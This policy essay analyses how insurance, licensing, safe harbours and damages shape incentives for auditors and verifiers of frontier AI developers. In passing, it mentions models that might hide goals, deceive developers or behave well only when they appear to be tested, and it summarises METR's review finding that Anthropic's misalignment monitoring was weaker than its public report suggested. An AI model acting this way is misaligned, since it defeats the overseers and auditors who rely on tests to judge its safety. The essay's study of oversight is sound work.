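Weil's account of competition works best when claims are frequent. Suppose a developer has a 1 per cent chance each year of causing a loss that uses up a $1 billion policy. Ignoring costs, a fair premium is $10 million a year. An insurer that charges $5 million has a 90 per cent chance of going ten years without a claim, and could take clients from more careful insurers throughout that time. The executives who set the price may have retired by the time the insurer has to pay.

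A liability insurer also pays only what its client legally owes. Ronen's insurer would compensate investors for misstatements, but Weil's would pay nothing if the victims couldn't prove their case against the developer, so it would share the developer's interest in defeating their claims. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that insurers have sometimes helped clients hide damaging information to protect them from lawsuits. Trout works for an AI insurer, which makes the admission more credible.

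An insurer therefore has a strong reason to find problems and get the developer to fix them before anyone is hurt. It has less reason to report them to the public, because its findings could become evidence for people whose claims it would have to pay.

### Risks the premium would miss

Weil accepts that the most extreme risks would barely affect the premium. In the earlier trillion-dollar example, the possible flaw would cause $1 billion of harm on average, but an insurer with only $1 billion to lose would add $1 million to the premium for it. A developer that removed the flaw would save only that $1 million, no matter how much safer this made everyone else.

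Weil proposes requiring insurers to disclose their risk assessments, making them liable for false ones, and having a public body oversee the risks that the premium doesn't reflect. Mandatory disclosure would help with the insurer's reluctance to publish bad news, and insurers already file their prices and policy terms with state regulators. Liability for false assessments is harder to make effective. Someone would have to show that an insurer had misjudged the probability of a very unlikely event, and if the event had already happened, the insurer might have no money left to pay damages.

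Weil argues that a government with enough expertise to police IVOs would have less reason to use private verifiers at all. His own plan raises the same problem, because the public body would still need that expertise for catastrophic risks, which are the hardest to assess. But its job would be narrower, since insurers would take over the more ordinary risks.

More money could come from developers sharing residual liability, or from the government. Weil points to the US terrorism insurance programme, in which the government shares the cost of extreme losses and total payouts are capped at $100 billion a year. But a government guarantee can make insurers less careful. *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), from the Washington think tank CSIS, notes evidence that the terrorism programme has had this effect. The paper favours the system used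 for nuclear power, in which the operator's own insurance pays first, then a pool funded by the whole industry, and then the government.

### Electrical fires and car crashes

Weil's main historical example is Underwriters Laboratories (UL), which tests products for safety. Fire insurers backed its founding in 1894 because they were paying for fires started by electricity and needed honest assessments of the new equipment. Manufacturers now fund UL instead, by paying it to test their products, which is a form of auditee-pays. Weil thinks this still works because the people who buy an appliance are usually the ones it could hurt, so they want serious tests. By contrast, an AI system can harm people who have never used it.

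Buyers are probably only part of the explanation. According to Trout and colleagues, electrical codes in the United States, Canada and Mexico require some products to be certified by an approved body such as UL, and retailers and insurers also look for UL's mark. UL would risk losing all this business if it began passing dangerous products. Its history therefore suggests that a certifier can stay credible while the companies it audits pay it, when powerful outsiders rely on its judgment.

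The fire insurers paid the claims and funded UL, which was not itself an insurer. UL was therefore closer to the auditor in Ronen's scheme than to an insurer that does its own audits. Its early success is better evidence for having the people who bear the losses pay the auditor than for making the auditor bear those losses.

The same is true of Weil's other example, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which US car insurers fund to crash-test and rate cars. Trout and colleagues report that the risk of serious injury or death in a rollover was 27 per cent lower in cars from 2010–16 than in those from 1995–99, and attribute much of the improvement to design changes that the institute's ratings prompted. Carmakers redesign their cars to get better ratings, regulators can then raise the legal minimum, and the institute makes its tests harder.

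Weil says the ratings stay honest because insurers have money at stake. But those insurers cover drivers, while the institute rates carmakers, so a carmaker with a poor rating can't punish the institute by taking its business elsewhere. Under Weil's plan, an AI developer could do that to an insurer. A closer parallel would be a laboratory that tests developers' models and is funded by the insurers of the businesses that use those models.

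The institute also came decades after compulsory insurance began. CSIS dates the first state law requiring car insurance to 1927, in Massachusetts, and the institute's founding to 1959. By then, car insurers had data on a great many crashes, far more than AI insurers have on catastrophes.

### Do insurers make their clients safer?

Legal scholars disagree about how much insurers reduce harm. Omri Ben-Shahar and Kyle Logue argued in 2012 that insurers can be effective private regulators, since they can reward careful clients with lower premiums and set conditions for cover. Kenneth Abraham and Daniel Schwarcz replied in 2022 that insurers' power to do this has serious limits. An insurer can profit from a risky client by charging a high enough premium, so it doesn't always need to make the client safer.

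Anaesthesia is one of the optimists' strongest cases. When malpractice premiums rose in the 1970s, US insurers and anaesthetists began pooling confidential claims to find out what was going wrong. Insurers then offered discounts of 15 to 25 per cent to doctors who adopted safer practices. Deaths fell from about 1 in 10,000 patients in the 1970s to 1 in 100,000 in the 1990s, according to Trout and colleagues, who say the project is widely regarded as a major cause. Medical technology also improved over those decades, so insurers were not responsible for the whole decline.

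Nuclear insurers have judged rare risks reasonably well. In the 1970s they estimated that a serious accident would happen about once in every 400 years of reactor operation, while a government report estimated once in 20,000. A later study found that the insurers' figure was roughly right. This partly answers the worry about underpricing, although a serious nuclear accident is better defined than the many harms AI could cause.

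Cyber insurance is the main counterexample. According to CSIS's summary of a 2025 study by Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff, insurers competed on price and breadth of cover instead of making clients improve their security. They required few precautions, enforced them inconsistently, and may have helped finance ransomware gangs by routinely reimbursing ransoms. Insurers eventually agreed on some minimum precautions, such as a second proof of identity at login. Trout and colleagues think earlier agreement might have lessened the surge in ransomware in 2020 and 2021.

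The difference seems to be what insurers could see and whether they worked together. The anaesthesia project pooled claims and identified specific practices that saved lives. Cyber insurers faced criminals who adapted to new defences, couldn't see inside their clients' systems, and kept their data to themselves for years. AI insurers could easily repeat these mistakes.

### The AI insurance market in late 2026

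Many insurers are trying to avoid AI risks. In 2026 more than 60 US insurers filed to exclude AI from some of their policies, and state regulators have approved over 80 per cent of such requests, according to CSIS. One insurer's wording rules out any claim involving "any actual or alleged use" of AI, so a company could lose cover for a claim that merely alleges AI use. Some insurers have permission to exclude AI but haven't done so.

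Many older policies don't mention AI, so it's unclear whether they cover it. Lucas (2026) warned in November, in *Why your clients probably aren’t covered for AI*, that exclusions were spreading and that most businesses hadn't checked their cover. Erin Kenneally says in *AI Exclusions Are Spreading. Most Companies Don't Know They've Lost Cover* (Hinton, 2026) that insurers are removing AI from policies faster than they are adding it, though she runs a company that wants to sell insurers the evidence to price AI risk.

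Insurers also have little experience to draw on. Sellers (2026), in *Deepfakes and copyright suits are writing AI's first loss history*, describes a study of 713 incidents and 249 lawsuits. Few of these involved businesses that merely use AI, which are the customers most insurers would cover.

Some specialist cover is available. Munich Re has insured the performance of AI models since 2018, and pays if a system falls below an agreed level of accuracy. Insurance Business' *AI exclusions are spreading* (2026) reports that a start-up called Harbor has raised $10 million to monitor companies' AI agents, block harmful actions and insure the risk that remains. But the amounts are small compared with the harm AI could do. In the earlier testing example, a missed defect did $1 billion of harm. If an insurer had to pay for every missed defect, up to the limit of its policy, it would find the following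 amount of testing worthwhile:

| Cover | Policy limit | Worth spending on tests | Chance of missing a defect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Armilla, a specialist AI insurer | $25 million | nothing | 100% |
| Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company | $50 million | $0.8 million | 58% |
| OpenAI's own cover, as reported in 2025 | $300 million | $3.4 million | 10% |
| Full cover | $1 billion | $5.1 million | 3% |

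Even OpenAI's insurance cover is far below some existing claims. Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion from its own funds to settle a copyright case. If Congress required much more cover than insurers would sell, either developers would have to stop work or legislators would have to lower the requirement.

Both companies have reportedly considered setting up their own insurers, known as captives, as the largest audit firms have done. If the law let developers meet the requirement with a captive, the insurer would be part of the company it was supposed to check.

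The market for AI insurance may grow. CSIS reports that Abraham, who is sceptical of insurers as regulators, and Catherine Sharkey argued in May 2026 that fears that AI is uninsurable would prove "exaggerated or unwarranted". They expect a dedicated market to develop, as it did for cyber risks. Trout and colleagues think businesses could buy billions of dollars of cover by 2030 if insurers cooperate. But more cover won't make AI safer if insurers sell it as they sold cyber insurance.

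### A company that writes the standard, audits and insures

The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) is the closest existing example of an insurer-auditor. It launched in 2025 with a plan to insure, audit and certify AI agents, according to Fortune (2025). It insures only clients certified against AIUC-1, a standard it wrote and updates every quarter. Clients keep their certificates only if their agents pass tests by outside evaluators every quarter. The voice-software company ElevenLabs became a named policyholder in February 2026.

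Combining these roles gives AIUC a reason to be strict. If it certifies an unreliable agent, it may have to pay for the damage, whereas an ordinary certifier usually keeps its fee. It can also use claims data to improve the tests.

This works only to the extent that AIUC bears the losses itself. Some specialist insurers mainly arrange policies that other companies back. CSIS describes Armilla as one of these, backed by firms in the Lloyd's of London market. If an insurer passes most of a claim to others but keeps the income from certificates, it gains from certifying more clients and loses little when one fails. The backers would then need to check the audits themselves.

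A certificate can also reassure people whom the policy doesn't protect. AIUC covers up to $50 million per client, so beyond that only its reputation is at risk. A company that writes both the standard and the policy has most reason to test for harms that the policy covers. If it excluded a danger from the policy, testing for that danger wouldn't save it any money on claims, but a customer who saw the certificate might assume that the agent was safe from that danger too. AIUC-1 focuses on how businesses use AI agents and sets no requirements for the companies that supply the underlying models, so it isn't a substitute for auditing a frontier developer.

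An insurer that audits its clients also has a conflict of interest after something goes wrong. Trout and colleagues point out that insurers can refuse a claim because the client failed to comply with the required standard. A company in AIUC's position could therefore read its standard generously when selling a policy and strictly when asked to pay. Other auditors don't normally gain from discovering later that a client they approved had broken the rules.

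AIUC also has a stake in the debate about standards. Trout and two co-authors work for the company, and their report compares AIUC-1 with three rival standards. They disclose the conflict and mention AIUC-1's drawbacks, including its burden on clients and frequent changes, but the conflict is still a reason for caution about their judgment that AIUC-1 offers outsiders robust guarantees.

Separating the roles would remove some of these conflicts. An independent body could write the standard, and an insurer could hire an outside auditor to test against it, as in Ronen's scheme. CSIS answers Weil partly by saying that an insurer relying on an IVO would still have its own money at risk. It adds that state bills would bar IVO staff from working for the developers they check or owning shares in them. CSIS's paper was funded by Fathom, a nonprofit that promotes IVOs. Under those bills' staff rules,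 a developer could still choose the most lenient IVO and pay its fees. If the insurer hired the IVO instead, the IVO would answer to a customer that loses money when the IVO misses a problem.

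## What would an auditor of an AI developer stand to lose today?

As of December 2026, an auditor that misses a dangerous flaw in an AI model may lose the client and some of its reputation. Victims could also bring a negligence claim, but they would struggle to win it. Under the July version of the FRONTIER Act, auditors of the largest developers would be safe from nearly all such claims but could lose their licences.

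### Auditors hired under the White House accord

In the White House Accord on Super Intelligence of 29 September, SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic promised to hire outside auditors. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up part of the message to the companies as "police yourselves".

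The accord contained four commitments but no dates. The companies and the administration agreed on dates in early December, and Stan lists them. By 31 December each company will hire its auditor, form an internal safety team and announce a timetable for technical controls. It has until 31 January to adopt minimum internal standards for those controls. The auditors will therefore start work before the standards are due. The companies will also write the standards themselves, so an auditor could truthfully report that a developer had met a standard that was too weak.

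The auditor's job is also vague. According to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, each company's internal team and its outside auditor are both supposed to "monitor model safety". Desai, who has criticised the accord for not defining independence, warns that an evaluator might be checking controls it helped design. Desai wants minimum qualifications, disclosure of conflicts and independent reviews of auditors' work, but doesn't propose that auditors pay for their mistakes.

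None of the dated commitments concerns an auditor's liability either, so it depends on ordinary law. The developer could sue over a careless audit, but it may have agreed to cap the damages. Strangers would have to sue in tort. Many American courts follow section 324A of the *Restatement (Second) of Torts*, an influential summary of case law, which applies to people whose work for a client is necessary to protect others. If they are careless, they can owe compensation for physical harm in three situations:

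- Their carelessness increased the risk.
- They had taken over a duty that the client owed to the victims.
- The harm happened because the client or the victims relied on their work.

The third is probably the most promising for someone hurt by an AI system, since a developer might have released a model because of its audit. But the victim would have to prove that, without the favourable audit, the developer would have held the model back or fixed it. The rule also doesn't cover purely financial losses, such as a company's lost sales after a cyberattack.

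Investors might have a better claim if a developer quoted its safety audit when selling shares to the public. The auditor might then count as an expert under Section 11 and have to prove that it wasn't negligent. But the auditor would first have to consent to being quoted, and it could refuse, as the credit rating agencies did in 2010.

### The FRONTIER Act: a licence at risk instead of damages

Three Republicans and three Democrats sponsored the FRONTIER Act when it reached the House on 23 July, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026). Lori Trahan, one of its two lead sponsors, has since revised it. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that the revised bill still relies on IVOs, sets no binding federal safety standards and leaves stronger state laws in force. Jay Obernolte, the other lead sponsor, has not formally joined the revised bill.

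The July text, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), provides for two kinds of audit. Every large developer (one that has spent at least $1 billion on AI in three years and earned more than $50 million) would hire an outsider each year to check whether it had followed its own safety framework. The largest developers, with at least $10 billion in AI spending and more than $5 billion in revenue, would also hire a licensed IVO to judge whether their precautions were good enough. The IVO's judgment is harder to make and more useful, because a developer can fully comply with an inadequate framework.

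The developer chooses its auditor in both cases. The bill bars a developer and its annual auditor from having a financial interest in each other, and forbids fees that depend on the audit's result. But the developer could still replace a critical auditor the following year. For IVOs, the bill leaves the rules on conflicts of interest to the regulator.

An IVO would find it easier than most paid auditors to report bad news. At least every six months, it would send its findings to the government and the developer at the same time, so the developer couldn't ask for changes to a finished report before the regulator saw it. If the IVO later discovered that a favourable finding was no longer valid, it would have seven days to say so. It would have to refer an imminent catastrophic risk to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours.

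However, the IVO would owe almost nobody damages. If it held a licence when it assessed a model, it would be immune from claims over any catastrophe the model caused. The one exception is for death or serious physical injury caused by "willful misconduct", which the victim would have to prove by clear and convincing evidence. The bill takes its definition of willful misconduct from the law that protects makers of vaccines and other products used in public health emergencies. To meet it, a person must have acted intentionally to achieve a wrongful purpose, known there was no justification, and disregarded a risk so great that harm was highly likely to outweigh any benefit.

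An IVO that carelessly overlooked a model's ability to help make a biological weapon would therefore owe the weapon's victims nothing. It would also owe nothing for knowingly hiding a flaw that led to a $20 billion cyberattack, if nobody died or was seriously injured. IAPP's *A bipartisan blockbuster bill on AI* describes a liability shield for IVOs already in the draft that preceded the July bill. The annual auditor gets no such immunity, so it could owe more for carelessly checking paperwork than an IVO would for carelessly misjudging a catastrophic risk.

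The bill also sets fines of up to $1 million a day for developers that break its rules on verification, but those rules include no fine for an IVO. They forbid an IVO to knowingly misrepresent anything important in a report, and other federal laws make it a crime to lie to the government. An IVO that was merely careless, however, would mainly risk losing its licence.

### How much is a licence worth?

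Under the U.S. House of Representatives text, the regulator must revoke an IVO's licence if models the IVO verified fail to reach an acceptable level of safety, even if the IVO was careful. The IVO can keep its licence only if it shows that it reported the weakness and recommended an adequate remedy, and that the developer was to blame for not carrying it out. This is close to strict liability, except that the IVO loses its licence instead of paying damages. The regulator wouldn't have to wait for a disaster, because a model can fall short of an acceptable level of safety before it hurts anyone.

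The deterrent effect depends on how many clients the IVO would lose. Suppose six developers must hire an IVO, and each is worth $20 million in future profit. As in the earlier reporting example, an IVO that reports a serious problem loses the client half the time. As in the testing example, a missed defect does $1 billion of harm and the best amount to spend on an audit is $5.1 million. If the regulator discovers every miss, and leaving aside the fees an IVO might lose by reporting what it finds, the licence has the following effects:

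| Developers the IVO works for | Value of its licence | Chance of exposure needed to deter a cover-up | Worth spending on each audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $20 million | 50% | nothing |
| 2 | $40 million | 25% | $0.5 million |
| 3 | $60 million | 17% | $1.1 million |
| 6 | $120 million | 8% | $2.1 million |

An IVO with all six clients would have the most to lose, but the government would hesitate to revoke its licence if nobody else could do the work. US prosecutors faced a similar problem when they decided not to indict KPMG. If six IVOs had one client each, the regulator could easily close one, but none would have much to lose. Licence revocation doesn't work very well in small specialist markets, and this one has fewer customers than almost any other.

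Revocation also penalises only missed problems. An IVO could protect itself by listing every weakness it could imagine and recommending a remedy for each, so that if something went wrong, it could probably point to a warning. The regulator would then have much the same difficulty as investors who received defensive credit ratings. The bill limits this tactic by requiring the recommended remedies to be adequate, but a long list of reasonable remedies would still hide the urgent ones.

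The regulator could use smaller and more frequent penalties instead. The bill lets it order a back-check, an extra assessment to "reproduce or validate" an IVO's findings. It also tells the regulator to write rules on when an IVO must take corrective action or lose its licence. If the regulator could also withhold part of a fee after a failed back-check, an IVO with one client would have something to lose well before a catastrophe. A different IVO would need to do the second assessment, preferably one the developer hadn't chosen.

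### A safe harbour protects the developer

A safe harbour protects a company from some liability if the company meets a condition, such as getting a certificate. It doesn't transfer that liability to the auditor who issued the certificate. If a certified model injures someone, a strong safe harbour may stop the victim from recovering anything from the developer, and the auditor may owe nothing either.

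California's SB 813 would have created such a safe harbour. State senator Jerry McNerney introduced the bill in 2025, but it failed to pass. In an early version, the state's attorney general would designate private bodies to certify AI models from developers who chose to take part. A developer could use the certificate as a defence against claims for personal injury or property damage involving the certified model. The attorney general could withdraw a body's designation, for instance if a model it certified caused significant harm. Certifiers would therefore have risked losing their designations, while developers got the immediate financial benefit.

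The policy writer Dean Ball, who later advised the Trump White House on AI, argued for a similar system in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025). Private bodies, authorised and overseen by the government, would certify developers that volunteered. In return, the developers would be protected from tort liability when customers misused their models. Ball argues partly that courts are a poor place to make AI policy, because judges and juries decide one case at a time, after the harm, and can't easily weigh the technical choices involved. Legislators are slow and would probably write rules that soon went out of date. Private bodies could hire specialists and revise their standards quickly.

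Under Ball's proposal, the protection wouldn't cover reckless or deceitful developers. A private body could withdraw it from a developer that broke the rules, and the government could revoke the licence of a body that ignored violations. The developer would thus have something to lose if it stopped cooperating, unlike in a voluntary scheme with no reward.

Fathom, the nonprofit that promotes IVOs, makes a similar argument for the FRONTIER Act. The government would set one public standard, the adequate mitigation of catastrophic risk, and competing verifiers would work out how to test for it. Their methods could improve as the technology changed, unlike a testing method written into law. The government could revoke a verifier's licence if its work proved inadequate in practice.

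Both arguments are strongest on speed and expertise. A law that specified today's tests would become outdated, and a government that can't hire enough AI specialists may be better at judging verifiers than at judging models. But competition improves what customers pay for, and the customers here are developers, who may want a fast, cheap and lenient assessment. The government's power to revoke licences can offset this only if the government often finds out about bad assessments, and catastrophes are too rare to reveal them often enough.

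A safe harbour can make the conflict worse by making the certificate more valuable. Suppose the certificate saves a developer so much in expected damages that the developer will pay twice as much for it, and each client becomes worth $40 million to the certifier instead of $20 million. In the reporting example, the penalty needed to deter a cover-up then doubles from $100 million to $200 million. A safe harbour also gives developers less reason to want thorough audits, because they have less to lose. Some US states did the reverse and made careless clients bear more of their own losses. Those clients then paid higher audit fees and had to correct their accounts less often.

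This doesn't rule out every safe harbour, because a voluntary audit system may need one to attract anyone. Legislators could limit the developer's protection to claims below a certain size, or make the certifier liable for some of the compensation the developer no longer owes. They could also require audits without offering any protection. Illinois legislators passed SB 315, which requires independent third-party audits, according to IAPP. Connecticut is piloting IVOs, which is a cheaper way to learn whether verifiers agree about the same developer.

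The FRONTIER Act takes the mandatory route too. As of July, it offered developers some protection from new state rules, according to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), but its verification rules gave immunity from lawsuits to the IVOs, not the developers. A victim could still sue the developer, which has far more money than an IVO, so some deterrence would remain. But this liability gives the developer a reason to hire a good auditor only if it expects to be caught, and it gives the auditor no reason to report what it finds.

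Hashim and colleagues report that a newer bill, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, would require approval before a developer released an advanced model, and would rely on IVOs. Another, the SAFE AI Act, is a discussion draft that would put government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against other people. This would avoid the auditee-pays conflict, because the evaluators would work for the government and wouldn't depend on the developer for their next contract. But they might have less to lose financially than a private auditor.

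### Why compulsory insurance may not help victims in Europe

Under the EU's AI Act, a developer that needs a certificate can usually choose and pay the notified body that does the assessment. Notified bodies face more direct penalties than IVOs would. If they break their duties under the Act, they risk fines of up to €15 million or 3 per cent of their worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, with a lower ceiling for small firms. A national authority can also restrict or withdraw their right to issue certificates.

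Article 31(9) requires notified bodies to take out "appropriate" liability insurance, unless their member state has assumed the liability or carries out the assessment itself. This insurance can help victims recover money even if the notified body is small, but it pays only what the notified body legally owes. The article doesn't give victims a claim against the notified body. National law decides whether they have one, and in the PIP cases, German and French courts reached opposite conclusions about the same certifier.

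The article also sets no minimum amount of cover. A policy of €5 million might be appropriate for a firm that certifies simple products, but it would pay 10,000 victims only €500 each. Some policies exclude deliberate misconduct, so its victims could get nothing from the insurer. To protect outsiders, legislators would have to give them a claim, set a minimum that reflects the possible harm, and limit the exclusions insurers can use against victims.

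Even then, few auditors of frontier developers would have to buy this insurance. The AI Act lets developers assess most kinds of high-risk system themselves, and notified bodies mainly assess some biometric systems and AI in products such as medical devices. The European Commission's AI Office supervises the general-purpose models that OpenAI and Anthropic sell, and the Act doesn't require a notified body to certify them.

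European developers' own liability is about to rise. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive treats software as a product, and applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. People injured by defective software will be able to claim from its manufacturer without proving negligence. The directive doesn't list notified bodies among the companies that must pay. A safe harbour lowers developers' liability and the directive raises it, but neither changes what the certifier owes.

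The main arrangements compare as follows:

| Arrangement | Who chooses and pays the auditor | What the auditor can lose | What the developer gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House accord | The developer | Damages under ordinary law | Keeps a voluntary promise |
| FRONTIER Act's annual audit (July text) | The developer, with no payment by result | Damages under ordinary law | Meets a legal duty |
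| FRONTIER Act's IVO (July text) | The developer, from licensed firms | Its licence, and damages only for injuries from willful misconduct | Meets a legal duty |
| California's SB 813 (early version, failed) | The developer, from designated bodies | Its designation | A defence against injury and property claims |
| EU notified body | The developer, from designated bodies | Fines, its designation and damages under national law | Can sell the product in the EU |

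In every row, the developer chooses. None of these arrangements includes the random assignment that was part of the successful pollution experiment in Gujarat.

### Is strict liability wrong for AI auditors?

Langenbucher argues that strict liability is a poor fit for AI auditors because the standards are unsettled, auditors have limited access to what they assess, and many are new firms with little reputation to protect.

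Standards for auditing AI developers are unsettled, so it is hard for an auditor to know what it must check, and therefore what it might have to pay for. An auditor of accounts can consult detailed rules on how to count revenue, but experts still disagree about how to show that a model won't deceive its developer. This uncertainty is a bigger problem under negligence than under strict liability, because only negligence requires a court to decide how much care was enough.

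This reply doesn't fully answer the objection. If no test can find a flaw, making the auditor pay for missing it will raise fees or drive auditors away, and it won't quickly produce a better test. Strict liability makes more sense for failures that auditors already know how to look for, such as poor protection against theft of a model, than for possible hidden goals in a model. A legislature could start with the failures auditors can already look for and add others as methods improve.

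Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of assurance for audits of frontier developers, ranging from a limited review to one that could withstand deliberate deception by the company. If an audit stated its level, readers would know how hard the auditor had looked, and a court would have something to compare the work with. Stating the level could also narrow the expectation gap.

Limited access is a fairer objection to strict liability, since an auditor can't find what a developer won't let it see. The best reply is that an auditor who would have to pay for hidden problems has a strong reason to demand access and to refuse to sign without it. But the threat to refuse gives the auditor leverage only if the developer needs a signature and can't get one from a less demanding firm.

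The U.S. House of Representatives text would require developers to give auditors and IVOs access to the records, systems and staff they reasonably needed. An IVO would have to describe any important limits in its report and keep its supporting materials for at least five years. But the developer could forbid the annual auditor to take notes or keep copies, which would protect trade secrets but could also leave a careful auditor unable to prove what it had checked.

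New firms with no reputation to lose arguably need another reason to be careful. If clients can't punish them by going elsewhere, the threat of damages is more useful than it would be for an established firm. But many new firms are also judgment-proof, meaning they have too little money to pay damages. Strict liability would therefore need to come with required insurance or a minimum amount of capital, and either requirement would keep some new firms out.

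Langenbucher's points are therefore better arguments for limiting strict liability than for abandoning damages. They also don't justify the FRONTIER Act's immunity, which would protect IVOs even from negligence claims. A better argument for the immunity is that no firm would otherwise take the work, because a single lawsuit over a catastrophe could ruin it. But a cap on damages could meet most of that concern. An IVO liable for up to, say, five times its annual fee would know the most it could owe, and it would still lose money if it was careless.

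Brundage and colleagues rely more on independence than on damages. They recommend that auditors disclose their financial ties to developers and that people wait before moving between a developer and its auditor. They also want standard contract terms that stop the developer from controlling the audit, and experiments with forms of payment that weaken the tie between developer and auditor. These measures limit influence on the auditor, but they do little to make an independent auditor look hard enough. The proposed levels of assurance would have to address that.

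### A critic without a fee

An outside reviewer can be critical with hardly any money at risk. In October 2026 METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, published its *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Anthropic had claimed that, as of July, its models posed a low risk of causing catastrophic harm by acting against the company's intentions. METR's best guess was that this was right, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough, rather than because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. It called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". It also wasn't confident that the report's methods would detect a higher risk.

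METR saw examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, which led METR to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. The review shows that access can reveal problems that readers of a published report couldn't discover, even when the reviewer has no power to withhold a certificate.

METR had no audit fee to lose by criticising Anthropic. It depends on donations and has a policy of not taking payment from AI companies for its evaluations, though it has used free access to models and computing credits from them. It also faced little liability, because no statute made it answerable for the review, and someone hurt by one of Anthropic's models would have trouble proving that the harm happened because anyone relied on such a critical assessment.

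So METR's candour can't have come from fear of damages. Its candour fits the view that an auditor faces much less pressure when the developer isn't paying it. But one review isn't much evidence, and METR still needs developers to share unpublished material. A developer could respond to harsh reviews by sharing less next time. Donors would also struggle to fund detailed reviews of every developer several times a year.

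The review shows another problem for liability. METR concluded, roughly, that the risk was probably low but the evidence didn't prove it. That judgment might have been reasonable even if a catastrophe had happened the next month, just as a company with a good credit rating sometimes defaults. An auditor who had to pay for being wrong would be tempted to leave out the best guess, which is useful to readers, and report only the doubts.

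### Would damages deter a careless audit of a frontier model?

Damages can influence an auditor only if failures become visible, people trace them to the audit, the auditor can pay, and the loss reaches the people who make the decisions. An audit of a frontier model would only partly meet each condition.

A large cyberattack would be visible, but many failures would not. A thief might copy a model without anyone noticing, a dangerous ability might go unused for years, or a model might behave well whenever it appeared to be under test. The U.S. House of Representatives text would reveal more of these failures by requiring developers to report serious incidents within 72 hours, including a stolen model or a loss of control even if nobody was hurt. These reports would be confidential, though, and the IVO's reports to the government would be exempt from freedom of information requests. The regulator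 could use them to revoke a licence, but a victim might never learn about them.

Tracing a failure to the audit would be harder than it was for PIP's implants, where the gap in purchases was visible in the company's records. Developers update their models often, and customers build their own software with them. Suppose an auditor approves a model in March, the developer retrains it in May, and a customer gives it access to a power company's systems in July. If the model causes a blackout in August, the auditor can blame any of the later changes. An IVO's duty to correct its findings as a model changes would weaken this excuse, but an annual auditor could use it for most of the year.

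Few specialist auditors could pay for a catastrophe. Under the July text, a risk counts as catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do more than $1 billion of damage to property. A $1 billion loss is 20 times the $50 million limit of AIUC's policies. The bill's licensing requirements don't include a minimum amount of capital or insurance, though the regulator might be able to add one. Weil's plan to have insurers do the IVO's work would put at least some money behind each assessment.

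The last condition is the easiest to meet. An IVO's lead partner would have to sign each report and certify that it was accurate and left out nothing important, and the IVO would remain responsible for any work it subcontracted. A named partner can't easily blame the rest of the firm. But revoking the firm's licence wouldn't necessarily stop that partner from joining another IVO. The regulator could also bar partners who knowingly signed false reports, which would deter even those whose firms had no money to lose.
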